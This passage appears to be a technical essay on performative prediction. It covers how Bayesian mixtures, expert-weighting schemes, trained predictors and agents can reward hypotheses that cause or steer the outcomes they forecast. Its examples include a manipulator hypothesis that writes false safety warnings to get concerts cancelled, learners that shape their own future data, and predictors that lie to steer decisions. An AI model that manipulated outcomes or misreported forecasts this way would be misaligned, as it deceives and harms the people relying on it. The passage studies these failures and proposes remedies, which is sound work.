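A single successful manipulator also can't keep surprising the mixture indefinitely. Just as a Bayesian trader is never poorer than the account that follows any one of its hypotheses, the mixture's total log loss can exceed that of hypothesis $i$, with starting weight $w_i$, by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$. This holds whatever caused the outcomes. For a manipulator that starts at 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats, and the two cancellations above use up almost all of it. After that, the mixture forecasts the sabotage nearly as well as the manipulator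 does. The mixture can keep forecasting badly only if every hypothesis does, for example because several manipulators keep spoiling one another's forecasts. However, log loss measures only forecast error, so this bound doesn't limit the harm from cancelled concerts.

### Betting on what one can cause

Prediction markets have a similar weakness, known as the assassination-market problem. A security might cost 0.01 and pay 1 if a public figure dies this year. Someone willing to murder that person could then multiply their money by a hundred. The less likely an event seems, the more a trader can earn by causing it. When the American defence research agency DARPA proposed a market on political events, the press called it "terrorism futures", and the plan failed.

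Sports betting and share trading create the same temptation, but laws and social norms mostly restrain it. Traders can also allow for sabotage. If they think there is a 5% chance that somebody will cause an event that otherwise has a 1% chance, they will set the price at about 0.06. Prices can then be right on average, even though sabotage makes the events harder to predict. A hypothesis in a mixture can lose only its weight, while a saboteur in a market needs money to bet with and risks prison.

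### Is this a fault in Bayes' rule?

In probability theory, a hypothesis is a statement about the world, which can't write safety warnings or want anything. However, a computer that runs a mixture of complicated hypotheses may store each one as a program, and a program can write text as well as assign probabilities. The argument doesn't require these programs to have desires, only that some hypothesis's text happens to cause what its probabilities predict.

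Bayes' rule cannot create such a hypothesis, so the original list has to contain one. To gain an advantage, the hypothesis would have to predict the effects of its comments better than other hypotheses do, so random comments that only made concerts harder to predict would not be enough. This ability seems unlikely to arise by chance if the effects depend on how human readers react. The advantage would be much easier to gain if the log were itself part of the data to be predicted, since a program can readily predict its own text.

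Another objection is that the manipulator deserves its weight because it had information about the cancellation that its rivals lacked. This is correct by the standard of Bayes' rule, but the manipulator had that information because it caused the cancellation. It may forecast worse than its rivals for every concert it does not interfere with.

Removing the log would help in this example, because a hypothesis with a weight of 1% can move the published forecast by at most one percentage point, while a comment in the log might lead someone to close a venue. But developers keep logs so that people can check how a program reaches its conclusions, and a hypothesis could still affect the data through other channels. The forecast itself is one whenever somebody acts on it. A system that picks its own training examples according to its uncertainty has another, even if no human reads its output.

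### An honest rival that sees it coming

Suppose the list also contains an honest hypothesis that never writes in the log but accurately predicts how the staff will react to the manipulator's warnings. Like the manipulator, it gives cancellation a probability of 90%. If both start at 1%, each has a weight of 32% after the first cancellation and almost 50% after the second. The honest hypothesis gains as much weight as the manipulator, but the sabotage still increases the manipulator's weight.

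A high starting weight on the honest hypothesis makes more difference. If the honest hypothesis starts with 50% of the weight, the mixture gives the first cancellation a probability of 46%, and the manipulator's weight rises only from 1% to 1.9%. The manipulator can never overtake the honest hypothesis, because the two make the same forecasts.

This protection fails if the manipulator can hide its plan from the honest hypothesis. Suppose the manipulator chooses one of ten concerts at random and gets it cancelled 90% of the time. The honest hypothesis accounts for this habit but can't tell which concert was chosen, so it gives each one a 9% chance of being cancelled. The manipulator gives its target 90%. Each success therefore multiplies the odds in the manipulator's favour by ten, and the honest hypothesis eventually loses nearly all its weight, although its probabilities are correct given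 everything it can observe. The survival bound for C does not apply here because it assumed that C had access to everything that went into the published forecast. The honest hypothesis would be safe if it could see the manipulator's forecast before making its own, since a manipulator cannot gain weight from its plan without forecasting it.

### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether ordinary training methods find ways to improve their scores by changing their future data. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point. The learner's objective is to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect, even though cooperating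 would earn more in the long run.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, learners in large populations often cooperated, especially when replacements were frequent. Earlier cooperation raised a learner's later rewards, and the selection step compared rewards regardless of their source.

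Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in a better position. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can make the same mistake without any selection among learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

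In a second test, the learner had to predict two random quantities, each with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But a prediction above 0.5 for one removed the random variation in the other on the next step. Here, too, ordinary training gave the intended answer, and population-based training often led learners to make less accurate predictions on one step to make the next step easier.

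Krueger and colleagues' remedy was context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the next learner to arrive benefits from any cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in small populations with very frequent selection. The method works because selection among rivals favours a change in the data only if the component that causes it benefits more than the others. For the same reason, a comment that makes concerts easier for every hypothesis to predict leaves Bayesian weights unchanged.

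Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused more change, but only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built users' reactions to articles into the simulation, so the results show that a training method can amplify such changes, but not how large they are on real news sites.

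### Experts who misreport their beliefs

An expert who cannot affect events may still gain weight by lying about how likely they are. FiveThirtyEight published ratings of polling firms and used them to weight polls, so a firm's rating affected both its reputation and its influence. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) models experts who report whatever maximises their expected weight. Each round, the system multiplies an expert's weight by a factor $f(p,r)$, which depends on the reported probability $p$ and the outcome $r$. Experts have no reason to lie if and only if $f$ is a proper scoring rule.

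A common alternative is absolute loss, the distance between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects an absolute loss of 0.48 if they report 60%, but only 0.40 if they report 100%. Suppose each round multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − 0.1 × loss. An expert who believes this, correctly, and reports 60% every time will see their weight halve about every 98 rounds relative to that of an expert who reports 100%. The accurate component vanishes without any feedback, because the scoring rule rewards overconfidence.

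Roughgarden and Schrijvers asked how well a system can do if its own performance must be measured by absolute loss. When experts are honest, a standard method that always predicts 0 or 1 has at most about twice the loss of the best expert in the long run, and randomised methods can match the best expert. When experts are selfish, the standard method's loss can be up to four times what the best expert's would have been with honest reports. Updating the weights by the spherical rule, a proper score, guarantees a factor of at most $2+\sqrt2$, or about 3.41, and a randomised method based on the Brier score, also proper, lowers this to 2.62. Under mild conditions, no method of this kind can guarantee that regret per round tends to zero.

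Those are worst cases. In a simulation, ten experts alternated between well-informed and badly informed periods. After 200,000 rounds, the total loss of the methods that made honesty optimal was 0.3% above the best expert's, while the standard method's was still 14% above.

#### When experts care about their share

In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight would leave their influence unchanged. Proper scores then no longer guarantee honest reports. Suppose there are three experts with equal weights, and the system multiplies each weight by one minus half the squared error, then rescales the total to one. One expert believes that an event has a 50% chance, and the other two report 0%. If the event happens, the other two lose a lot of weight,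 so each unit of weight the first expert keeps gives it a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore maximizes its expected share by reporting about 53% instead of 50%.

Freeman and colleagues' solution is to compare every expert's loss with the weighted average loss:

$$\pi_i' = \pi_i\Bigl(1-\eta\bigl(\ell_i-\sum_j \pi_j\ell_j\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $\pi_i$ is an expert's share, $\ell_i$ is its loss under a proper score between 0 and 1, and η is a small step size. The new shares always add up to one, so no rescaling is needed. An expert's new share falls in a straight line with its own loss, at the same rate whatever happens and whatever the others report. Maximising the expected share is therefore the same as minimising the expected loss, which requires honesty.

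With $K$ experts and $T$ rounds, the regret of this method is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for a suitable step size. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.03 per round.

The rule also slows a manipulator that causes rare events, because one outcome can multiply an expert's share by at most 1 + η. With squared error and η = 0.1, the first cancelled concert would raise the manipulator's share from 1% to only 1.1%. It would need about 50 successes to reach half the weight, whereas under Bayes' rule one success almost gets it there. But an honest expert who is right about something rare also gains weight more slowly.

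Freeman and colleagues' second method is for systems that receive only the forecast of the expert they choose. In each round, it has a small probability of picking an expert uniformly at random. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the recommended settings give each expert at least a 0.8% chance of being chosen per round, so the system would test even an expert with almost no weight about 80 times. The proven bound on regret is weak in this case, at about 0.67 per round when the largest possible loss is 1.

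Both methods assume that experts care only about their share in the next round. Experts who plan further ahead can gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are tiny. For such experts, Freeman and colleagues propose holding a lottery after each event that more accurate experts are more likely to win. The system then follows the expert with the most wins. They prove that this method makes honesty optimal, but they do not prove that the method's average regret tends to zero.

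Freeman and colleagues tested the methods on forecasts of 267 American football games from the 2018–2019 season, made by 302 people who had forecast every game. The first method had almost the same regret as the standard one it resembles, although a third method, Hedge, did better than both. The partial-information method was only slightly worse than its standard counterpart. All methods received the same reports, so the tests measured how much performance the methods lose by encouraging honesty, but not whether more honest reports might improve it.

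### Scoring predictors against one another

These rules make honesty optimal for experts who can't affect the outcome. If someone bases a decision on a forecast, the forecaster can also gain by steering the decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that standard proper scores can still fail to produce correct forecasts when the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each possible action, even though the decision then can't change what each forecast is about.

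*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example from Othman and Sandholm, recast here as a choice between two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 25%. The doctor chooses the one with the higher forecast, then scores the predictor by log loss on the result. An honest predictor leads the doctor to choose A and has an expected loss of 0.69. If the predictor instead gives A only a 20% chance, the doctor chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The doctor doesn't discover the lie because A is never tried.

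Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_j)$$

Here $s$ is an ordinary proper score, and only forecasts for the chosen action count. For each treatment, the doctor considers the most favourable forecast from either predictor. If both predictors tell the lie about A, the doctor chooses B and each scores zero. But either predictor can then win 0.22 from the other by telling the truth about A, which leads the doctor to choose A. A predictor no longer gains by making the result easier to predict, because that raises both scores equally. Hudson proved that under this zero-sum scoring, every equilibrium leads to the best action and an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

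The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making events easier for everyone to predict, but it can still reward causing events when one predictor knows more than the others. A predictor who could secretly cause an event would win by being the only one to expect it. Bayes' rule also scores hypotheses relative to one another, and it rewarded the false safety warning for the same reason, because the other hypotheses did not foresee the warning's effect.

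Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately took into account how each forecast would affect the decision. Networks trained on their own score alone became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision maker towards, but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

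In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate decisions. He removed this behaviour fastest by making each network's forecast compete against a slightly different version, produced by randomly switching off some of the network's units. This competition worked better than training the network on data its forecasts could not affect. Since both forecasts came from the same network, the experiment did not test predictors with very different knowledge.

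## An agent that acts on its leading hypothesis

Unlike a forecasting mixture, a system that chooses actions observes only the results of the actions it takes, so a hypothesis can be right about an action and never be tested on it.

Suppose a courier firm's program chooses between two routes every morning. The main road always pays 0.5. The back road pays 0.9 according to hypothesis T and 0.1 according to hypothesis F, and both hypotheses give 0.5 for the main road. T is true but starts with a weight of 1%. The program's expected payoff from the back road is therefore

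$$0.01\times 0.9 + 0.99\times 0.1 = 0.108$$

so it takes the main road and receives 0.5. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves T's weight at exactly 1%. The next morning's calculation is identical. T survives for ever and never affects a single delivery. A program that follows only its most probable hypothesis behaves in the same way. Under either rule, T would need at least half of the weight to change the choice of route.

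F makes no visible mistakes. It is accurate in place and also accurate if in charge, because a program that followed F would take the main road and earn the 0.5 that F predicts. T is accurate in both ways too, but a program that followed T would earn 0.9.

### What a trial is worth

A program that plans ahead can count what it would learn from a trip on the back road as part of the trip's value. One trip settles which hypothesis is true. It costs 0.5 − 0.108 = 0.392 in expected payoff that day, and there is a 1% chance that it raises the payoff by 0.4 on every later day. With $N$ days still to come, the trip is worthwhile if

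$$0.01\times 0.4\times N > 0.392$$

or $N$ > 98. A program that cares equally about the next hundred days will therefore try the back road at once and discover that T is true. For a starting weight of $w$, the condition is $N > 1/w - 2$, so if T started at one in a million, the program would need to look almost a million days ahead. Random payoffs make trials less attractive. If the back road paid either 1 or 0, with a 90% chance of a 1 under T and 10% under F, one good day would raise T's weight only to 8%, and it would take three in a row to bring it above half.

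Some rival hypotheses can keep the program from ever trying the back road, however far ahead it plans. Suppose the other 99% of the weight belongs to a hypothesis H, which agrees with T about the main road but predicts that the firm will lose its licence on its first trip along the back road and earn nothing from then on. Trying the back road is now worth at most 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 a day, compared with 0.5 a day for staying on the main road. A longer horizon multiplies both values equally, so the program never makes the trip and never gets evidence against H.

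### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a general version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it, but it serves as a theoretical standard for what an agent with unlimited computing power could do. It already values information as much as its beliefs and discounting justify.

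Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a discounted average of future rewards. Let ξ be any mixture that gives every environment a positive weight, π any computable policy, and ε any positive number. The theorem states that there is another such mixture, ξ′, with the following property. After any history $h$ in which the agent has followed π so far, the next action of π is the only optimal one under ξ′, provided that

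$$V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the value that the original mixture ξ expects from continuing with π.

The proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays zero for ever from the first deviation. The new mixture is $\xi' = \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$, and the argument then has three steps:

1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. They stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for ν and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for ξ.
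2. Continuing with π has the same value under both, and by assumption it is more than ε.
3. Deviating is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than ε.

When ε is 0.01, the agent gives the threat a 99% probability. It sticks to any policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses the whole time.

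Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half. The agent still learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, since it observes the results. However, a threat about the future has no effect on an agent that cares only about the next reward. A Bayesian agent also eventually acts optimally if it looks further ahead as time passes and considers only environments where it can always return to any earlier state, because then no hypothesis can predict a permanent loss.

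AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to describe environments, since environments with shorter programs get more weight. Changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors when the task is only to predict a sequence, but it can completely change how an agent acts. The theorem shows only that bad priors exist, and Leike and Hutter call the ones they construct unnatural, so one might doubt that anyone would choose them. But there is no accepted definition of a natural programming language that would exclude the one behind the dogmatic prior, in which ordinary programs need to be only seven bits longer when ε is 0.01. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to lists of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. Its proof pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes it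 forever if it stops, and gives the twin much more weight.

### Choosing a hypothesis at random

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, gives weak hypotheses some influence. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then it updates the weights and draws again. The courier program would draw T, and take the back road, about once in every hundred draws. It would have a 63% chance of drawing T within 100 draws and a 99% chance within 460. If T were true, the program would earn 0.4 a day less than it could until it first drew T. If F were true, it would lose 0.4 a day from the time it drew T until the next draw.

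*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that this works for any countable list of environments that includes the true one. The agent follows each draw for long enough to cover nearly all of the future that matters under its discounting. The expected gap between the value of its policy and the best value still available then tends to zero. The proof relies on the true environment's weight not tending to zero. Under Thompson sampling, a hypothesis that keeps its weight also keeps getting chances to guide the agent. T never had those chances when the program maximised its expected payoff.

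The phrase "still available" is an important qualification. If H is true, the program will eventually draw T, take the back road and lose its licence. Every action then yields zero reward, so whatever the program does is optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside. They therefore prove a stronger result for environments in which mistakes are recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the beginning, and another follows the worst possible policy for $t$ steps before switching to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the expected values of their remaining futures tends to zero as $t$ grows. Under this assumption, and some conditions on discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's regret per step tends to zero.

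Recoverability is a strong assumption for an agent that discounts at a constant rate, because the agent always looks the same distance ahead and would have to recover faster and faster for the loss from recovery to disappear. If the agent looks further ahead as time passes, the assumption holds if the environment has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any of them to any other.

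Exploration can also waste reward when no mistake is permanent. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one option is known to give a reward of 1 − ε, and exactly one of $n$ others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Thompson sampling never takes the known option and tries about half of the others before it finds the best one. With $n$ = 100, ε = 0.001 and 100 rounds, it loses about 50 units of reward, while a Bayesian agent that takes the known option every time loses 0.1. BayesExp, a method that adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, also overcomes a dogmatic prior, but Leike and Hutter note that it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

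### Wrong models that fit everything they see

Economists call the courier program's situation a self-confirming equilibrium. In this equilibrium, people choose the best actions given their beliefs, and their beliefs correctly predict the results of those actions, but their beliefs about actions they never take can be completely wrong.

In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020) asked whether such beliefs could survive competition from better ones. In their model, each generation inherits a set of possible theories, fits them to the data that the previous generation produced, and acts on the best fit. Sets of theories that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Occasionally a few people, the mutants, adopt a larger set. A self-confirming equilibrium can resist every such mutation, even one that adds the true theory, because the old theory already fits the data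 perfectly and the mutants have no reason to change their behaviour. This is a fairly weak sense of resistance, because the old behaviour can continue but doesn't have to. People could learn what the other actions do if something forced them to experiment, but Fudenberg and Lanzani expect that to be much rarer than changes prompted by data that the old theory fails to explain.

A theory that fits the data better than the prevailing one can still fail to replace it, because a better fit can lead to worse decisions. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, people choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5. Their income equals their effort plus a random amount, and tax takes a sixth of income up to 5.33 and eleven-twelfths of anything above that. People who think that everyone pays a flat rate choose 5, which earns them about 2.60 after tax and the cost of effort. The best choice, 4, would earn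 2.80. Mutants who realise that the rate may rise with income fit a smooth curve to the same data. Most of these data come from incomes near the threshold, so the mutants overestimate how steeply tax rises in general and choose 3. They earn 2.50, less than everyone else, and so die out despite understanding the tax system better.

Mutants can also change a population without getting higher payoffs themselves. If they try an action that is equally good under the old theory but that nobody else was taking, everyone may learn from the results that a better action exists.

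#### When a correct challenger fails

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) describes a person who uses one model to make decisions while considering a rival. The person compares how well the two models explain the full record, and payoffs do not enter this comparison. The person switches if the rival's likelihood exceeds that of the current model by more than a factor α, which is greater than 1. A common recommendation in statistics is to require a factor of 20.

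Ba's main example is an artist who chooses an effort $a$ of 0, 1 or 2 at a cost of $a(a+0.5)$. Average sales are $(a+b)\,\omega$, where $b$ is the artist's talent and $\omega$ is the demand for art. The true values are $b = 1$ and $\omega = 2$, so the best effort is 1, which earns 2.5 after costs. The artist is certain of a wrong value for $b$ and estimates $\omega$ from sales.

An overconfident artist believes that their talent $b$ is 2, when it is actually 1. Sales are disappointing, so the artist concludes that demand is low and reduces effort, eventually to 0. True sales are then $(0+1)\times 2 = 2$. The artist's model fits this exactly with a demand of 1, since $(0+2)\times 1 = 2$, and if demand were that low, an effort of 0 would be the best choice. A rival model with the correct talent also predicts sales of 2, so further sales give the artist no reason to prefer it. The artist earns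 2 instead of 2.5 and may never discover the mistake.

An underconfident artist, who believes that $b$ = 0, cannot settle on one effort in this way. At an effort of 1, true sales are 4, so the artist infers a demand of 4 and an effort of 2 looks best. At an effort of 2, true sales are 6, so the artist infers a demand of 3 and an effort of 1 looks best again. No single level of demand explains both results, so the evidence for the correct rival keeps growing until the artist switches, however large α is.

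Ba proved that this difference determines which models can last. A model has a positive chance, under at least some prior, of withstanding every rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that someone using only that model could settle into permanently. A model without one can lose even to a copy of itself with a little of the truth mixed in, because the mixture fits better.

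The prior matters because the artist might switch before settling down. Suppose a model gives a prior weight of $c$ to parameter values that predict as well as the truth. If actions do not affect the data, the reasoning that limits a Bayesian trader's losses also shows that the evidence against the model can never exceed a factor of $1/c$, so the artist never switches if $c \ge 1/\alpha$. Ba showed that when actions do affect the data, the same condition still determines which priors protect a model against every rival, as long as some technical conditions rule out beliefs that can get stuck on the way. With α = 20, the overconfident artist's prior has to give at least 5% to a demand of 1. A correct model that spreads its prior over many values and gives only 2% to the true one would not meet this condition, so it can be less secure than a simpler model that is wrong.

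In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), Ba applied the same reasoning to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so they see nothing that contradicts them, while extreme optimists buy shares and gradually learn how the market behaves. A mistaken belief about an action is easier to correct if it makes the action look attractive.

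### Testing hypotheses that promise more

An agent could deliberately use this asymmetry by trying whatever a hypothesis claims is better than what it has now. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, turned this idea into a standard of rationality. In every round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis does the same, but its choice is only a recommendation and its estimate counts as a promise. The standard has two requirements:

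- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation, and the tests must justify the rejections.

Let $M$ be the set of rounds in which the agent tests the hypothesis, $r_t$ the reward in round $t$ and $h_t$ the promise. The record of the hypothesis up to round $T$ is

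$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t - h_t)$$

and the agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this sum falls without limit. In the courier example, T recommends the back road and promises 0.9, while the agent expects 0.5 from the main road. The agent must therefore test T. Every test pays exactly what T promised, so its record stays at zero and the agent cannot go on rejecting it. The agent's estimate has to rise to 0.9, and because it must not overestimate, it has to earn 0.9 on average too. If F were true, each test would lower T's record by 0.8, and the agent could justify staying on the main road.

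A hypothesis's record uses only the rounds in which the agent followed its recommendation. Unlike ordinary Bayesian scoring, it therefore measures how well the agent does when it follows the hypothesis, at least for one round. The difference matters if the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose option A gives a reward of $0.25 + p/2$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of choosing A, and option B always gives $p/4$ more than A. An agent that is certain to choose A receives 0.75 a round, and one that is certain to choose B receives 0.25. Yet the first agent has a regret of 0.25 a round and the second has none. This illustrates the problem that led Arora and colleagues to propose policy regret. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid it by not assigning rewards to options the agent did not take.

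#### How to meet the standard, and what it costs

The paper uses an auction. Every hypothesis has an account, which starts empty and receives a small allowance each round. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward. A hypothesis that keeps earning less than it bids runs out of money and must wait for its allowance to build up again. Hypotheses can overpay only with money from their allowances, so the agent stops overestimating on average if the allowances shrink towards zero. But each hypothesis's total allowance must also grow without limit, so that it can always save enough for another test.

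How long a true hypothesis waits to be tested depends on how quickly its allowance accumulates. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest paying hypothesis number $i$ an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. If T is tenth on the list, its allowance is $1/(100n)$, and it needs about 3 × 10²¹ days to save the slightly more than 0.5 required to outbid the main road. An allowance of $1/(100\sqrt n)$ also meets the requirements and brings the first test forward to about day 660. T then pays 0.5 and receives 0.9, which is enough to bid its full promise the next day, and it chooses the route from then on. However, larger allowances also let other hypotheses overpromise more in the meantime. Across the whole list, they could inflate the agent's estimates by an average of up to 0.12 a round over those 660 days, compared with 0.02 under the slower scheme.

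If T were false, the agent would have to keep testing it forever, but less and less often. With the faster allowance, the tests would come at around days 660, 2,100 and 4,300. The first million days would include about 50 tests, which would reduce the firm's total reward by about 20 units.

The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the extra factor can grow arbitrarily slowly but can't disappear. If the agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's next choice, recommend a different one and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis kept promising more.

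The largest loss can come from a single test. The standard measures only the reward in the current round, and all its guarantees are about the long run. If H were true, the auction would still send a courier down the back road on about day 660, and the firm would earn nothing after that.

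## A deployed model retrained on the data it produces

Many companies deploy a single model rather than a weighted set of hypotheses. They collect data while people use it, train a new model on those data, and deploy the new model in its place. Only the deployed model has any influence at a given time. Every candidate can still be scored on all the data, but those data all come from a world that is responding to the deployed model.

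Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper is also called *Performative Prediction*, put this process into mathematical form. They write θ for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises when the company deploys that model. The function $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution map. The company doesn't know it and can learn about it only by deploying models. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

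$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model $\theta_S$ has the lowest loss on its own data:

$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining a stable model on the data it produces gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it, even if a better model exists.

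An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. A gym publishes a forecast of the percentage of new members who will renew. If the forecast is 50%, 60% renew, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the renewal rate by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which matches the resulting renewal rate. The optimal forecast under squared loss is 70%, although only 65% of members then renew. The higher forecast moves the renewal rate further from 50%, which makes each member's decision easier to predict and lowers the expected loss from 0.2322 to 0.2300.

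### When the starting model does not matter

Perdomo and colleagues found a condition under which repeated retraining always leads to the same model. It depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** Changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
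- **Smoothness, β.** Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, by at most β. Changing the parameters by one unit has the same limit.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards everywhere, and its slope rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from the minimum.

Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that results from retraining on the data θ produces. Suppose two companies deploy models one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most εβ. Because each loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its minimum can move by at most εβ/γ. For any two models, therefore,

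$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

If ε is less than γ/β, every round of retraining brings the two companies' models closer together. When εβ/γ is 0.5, for example, ten rounds shrink the gap between them by a factor of about a thousand. Retraining converges to the only stable model, whichever model it starts from.

The self-fulfilling concert forecast meets this condition. With squared loss, β and γ are both 2, and the sensitivity is the feedback strength λ, so retraining converges whenever λ is below 1. At λ = 0.75, a website that first publishes 0.3 and then always publishes the latest sell-out rate reaches about 0.68 after ten rounds and converges to 0.7. The Bayesian mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 reached 0.7 in only 11% of runs, because it had no hypotheses in between. The retraining calculation assumes that the website measures each sell-out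 rate exactly. With limited data, retraining gets close to the stable model and then stays near it.

Weak feedback also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the data.

Convergence can fail if any of the three assumptions is violated. Suppose a model chooses a number θ between −1 and 1, its loss is $y\theta$, and the outcome $y$ is a small positive multiple of the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is positive, $y$ is positive, so retraining picks −1. The next outcome is negative, so retraining picks 1, and the model keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however weak the feedback is. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature to limit these jumps. Neural networks usually violate the convexity assumption too, but *Performative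 Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extended the convergence result to losses that are not convex in a model's parameters by using a different definition of sensitivity.

### Two candidates that both come true

When feedback is stronger, the model a system starts with can determine which model it ends up with. Suppose a driving school tells its learners how likely they are to pass the test. Model A always predicts 90%, and model B always predicts 50%. Learners who are told 90% keep practising, and 90% of them pass. Those who are told 50% get discouraged, and 50% of them pass. Each model's prediction therefore matches the pass rate exactly if the school deploys that model.

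| Deployed model | Learners who pass | A's expected log loss | B's expected log loss | Model that retraining selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.325 | 0.693 | A |
| B | 50% | 1.204 | 0.693 | B |

Both models are stable, but only A is optimal. If the school starts with B, it keeps B forever, because on the results collected while B is in use, A's loss would have been 1.204 nats per learner, compared with B's 0.693. More data only makes the school more confident in this choice. The school would observe A's loss of 0.325 only if learners saw A's forecasts.

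The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both come true, so even if the school could also publish numbers between them, the response would have to rise by an average of one point for each point the forecast rises. The sensitivity is therefore at least 1, but for squared loss the theorem requires it to be less than 1.

A small trial could reveal A's advantage if each learner reacts only to their own forecast. Suppose the school shows A's forecast to a random 1% of learners. In that group 90% pass, and A's loss is 0.325. The school has to score A on that group separately, because if it pools all the results, 50.4% of learners pass, A's loss is 1.195, and retraining still selects B. A would have the lower loss on the pooled data only once the school was showing its forecast to about 58% of learners. In a bank run, the outcome depends on what everyone reads, so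 even a separately scored trial on a few people would not reveal such an advantage.

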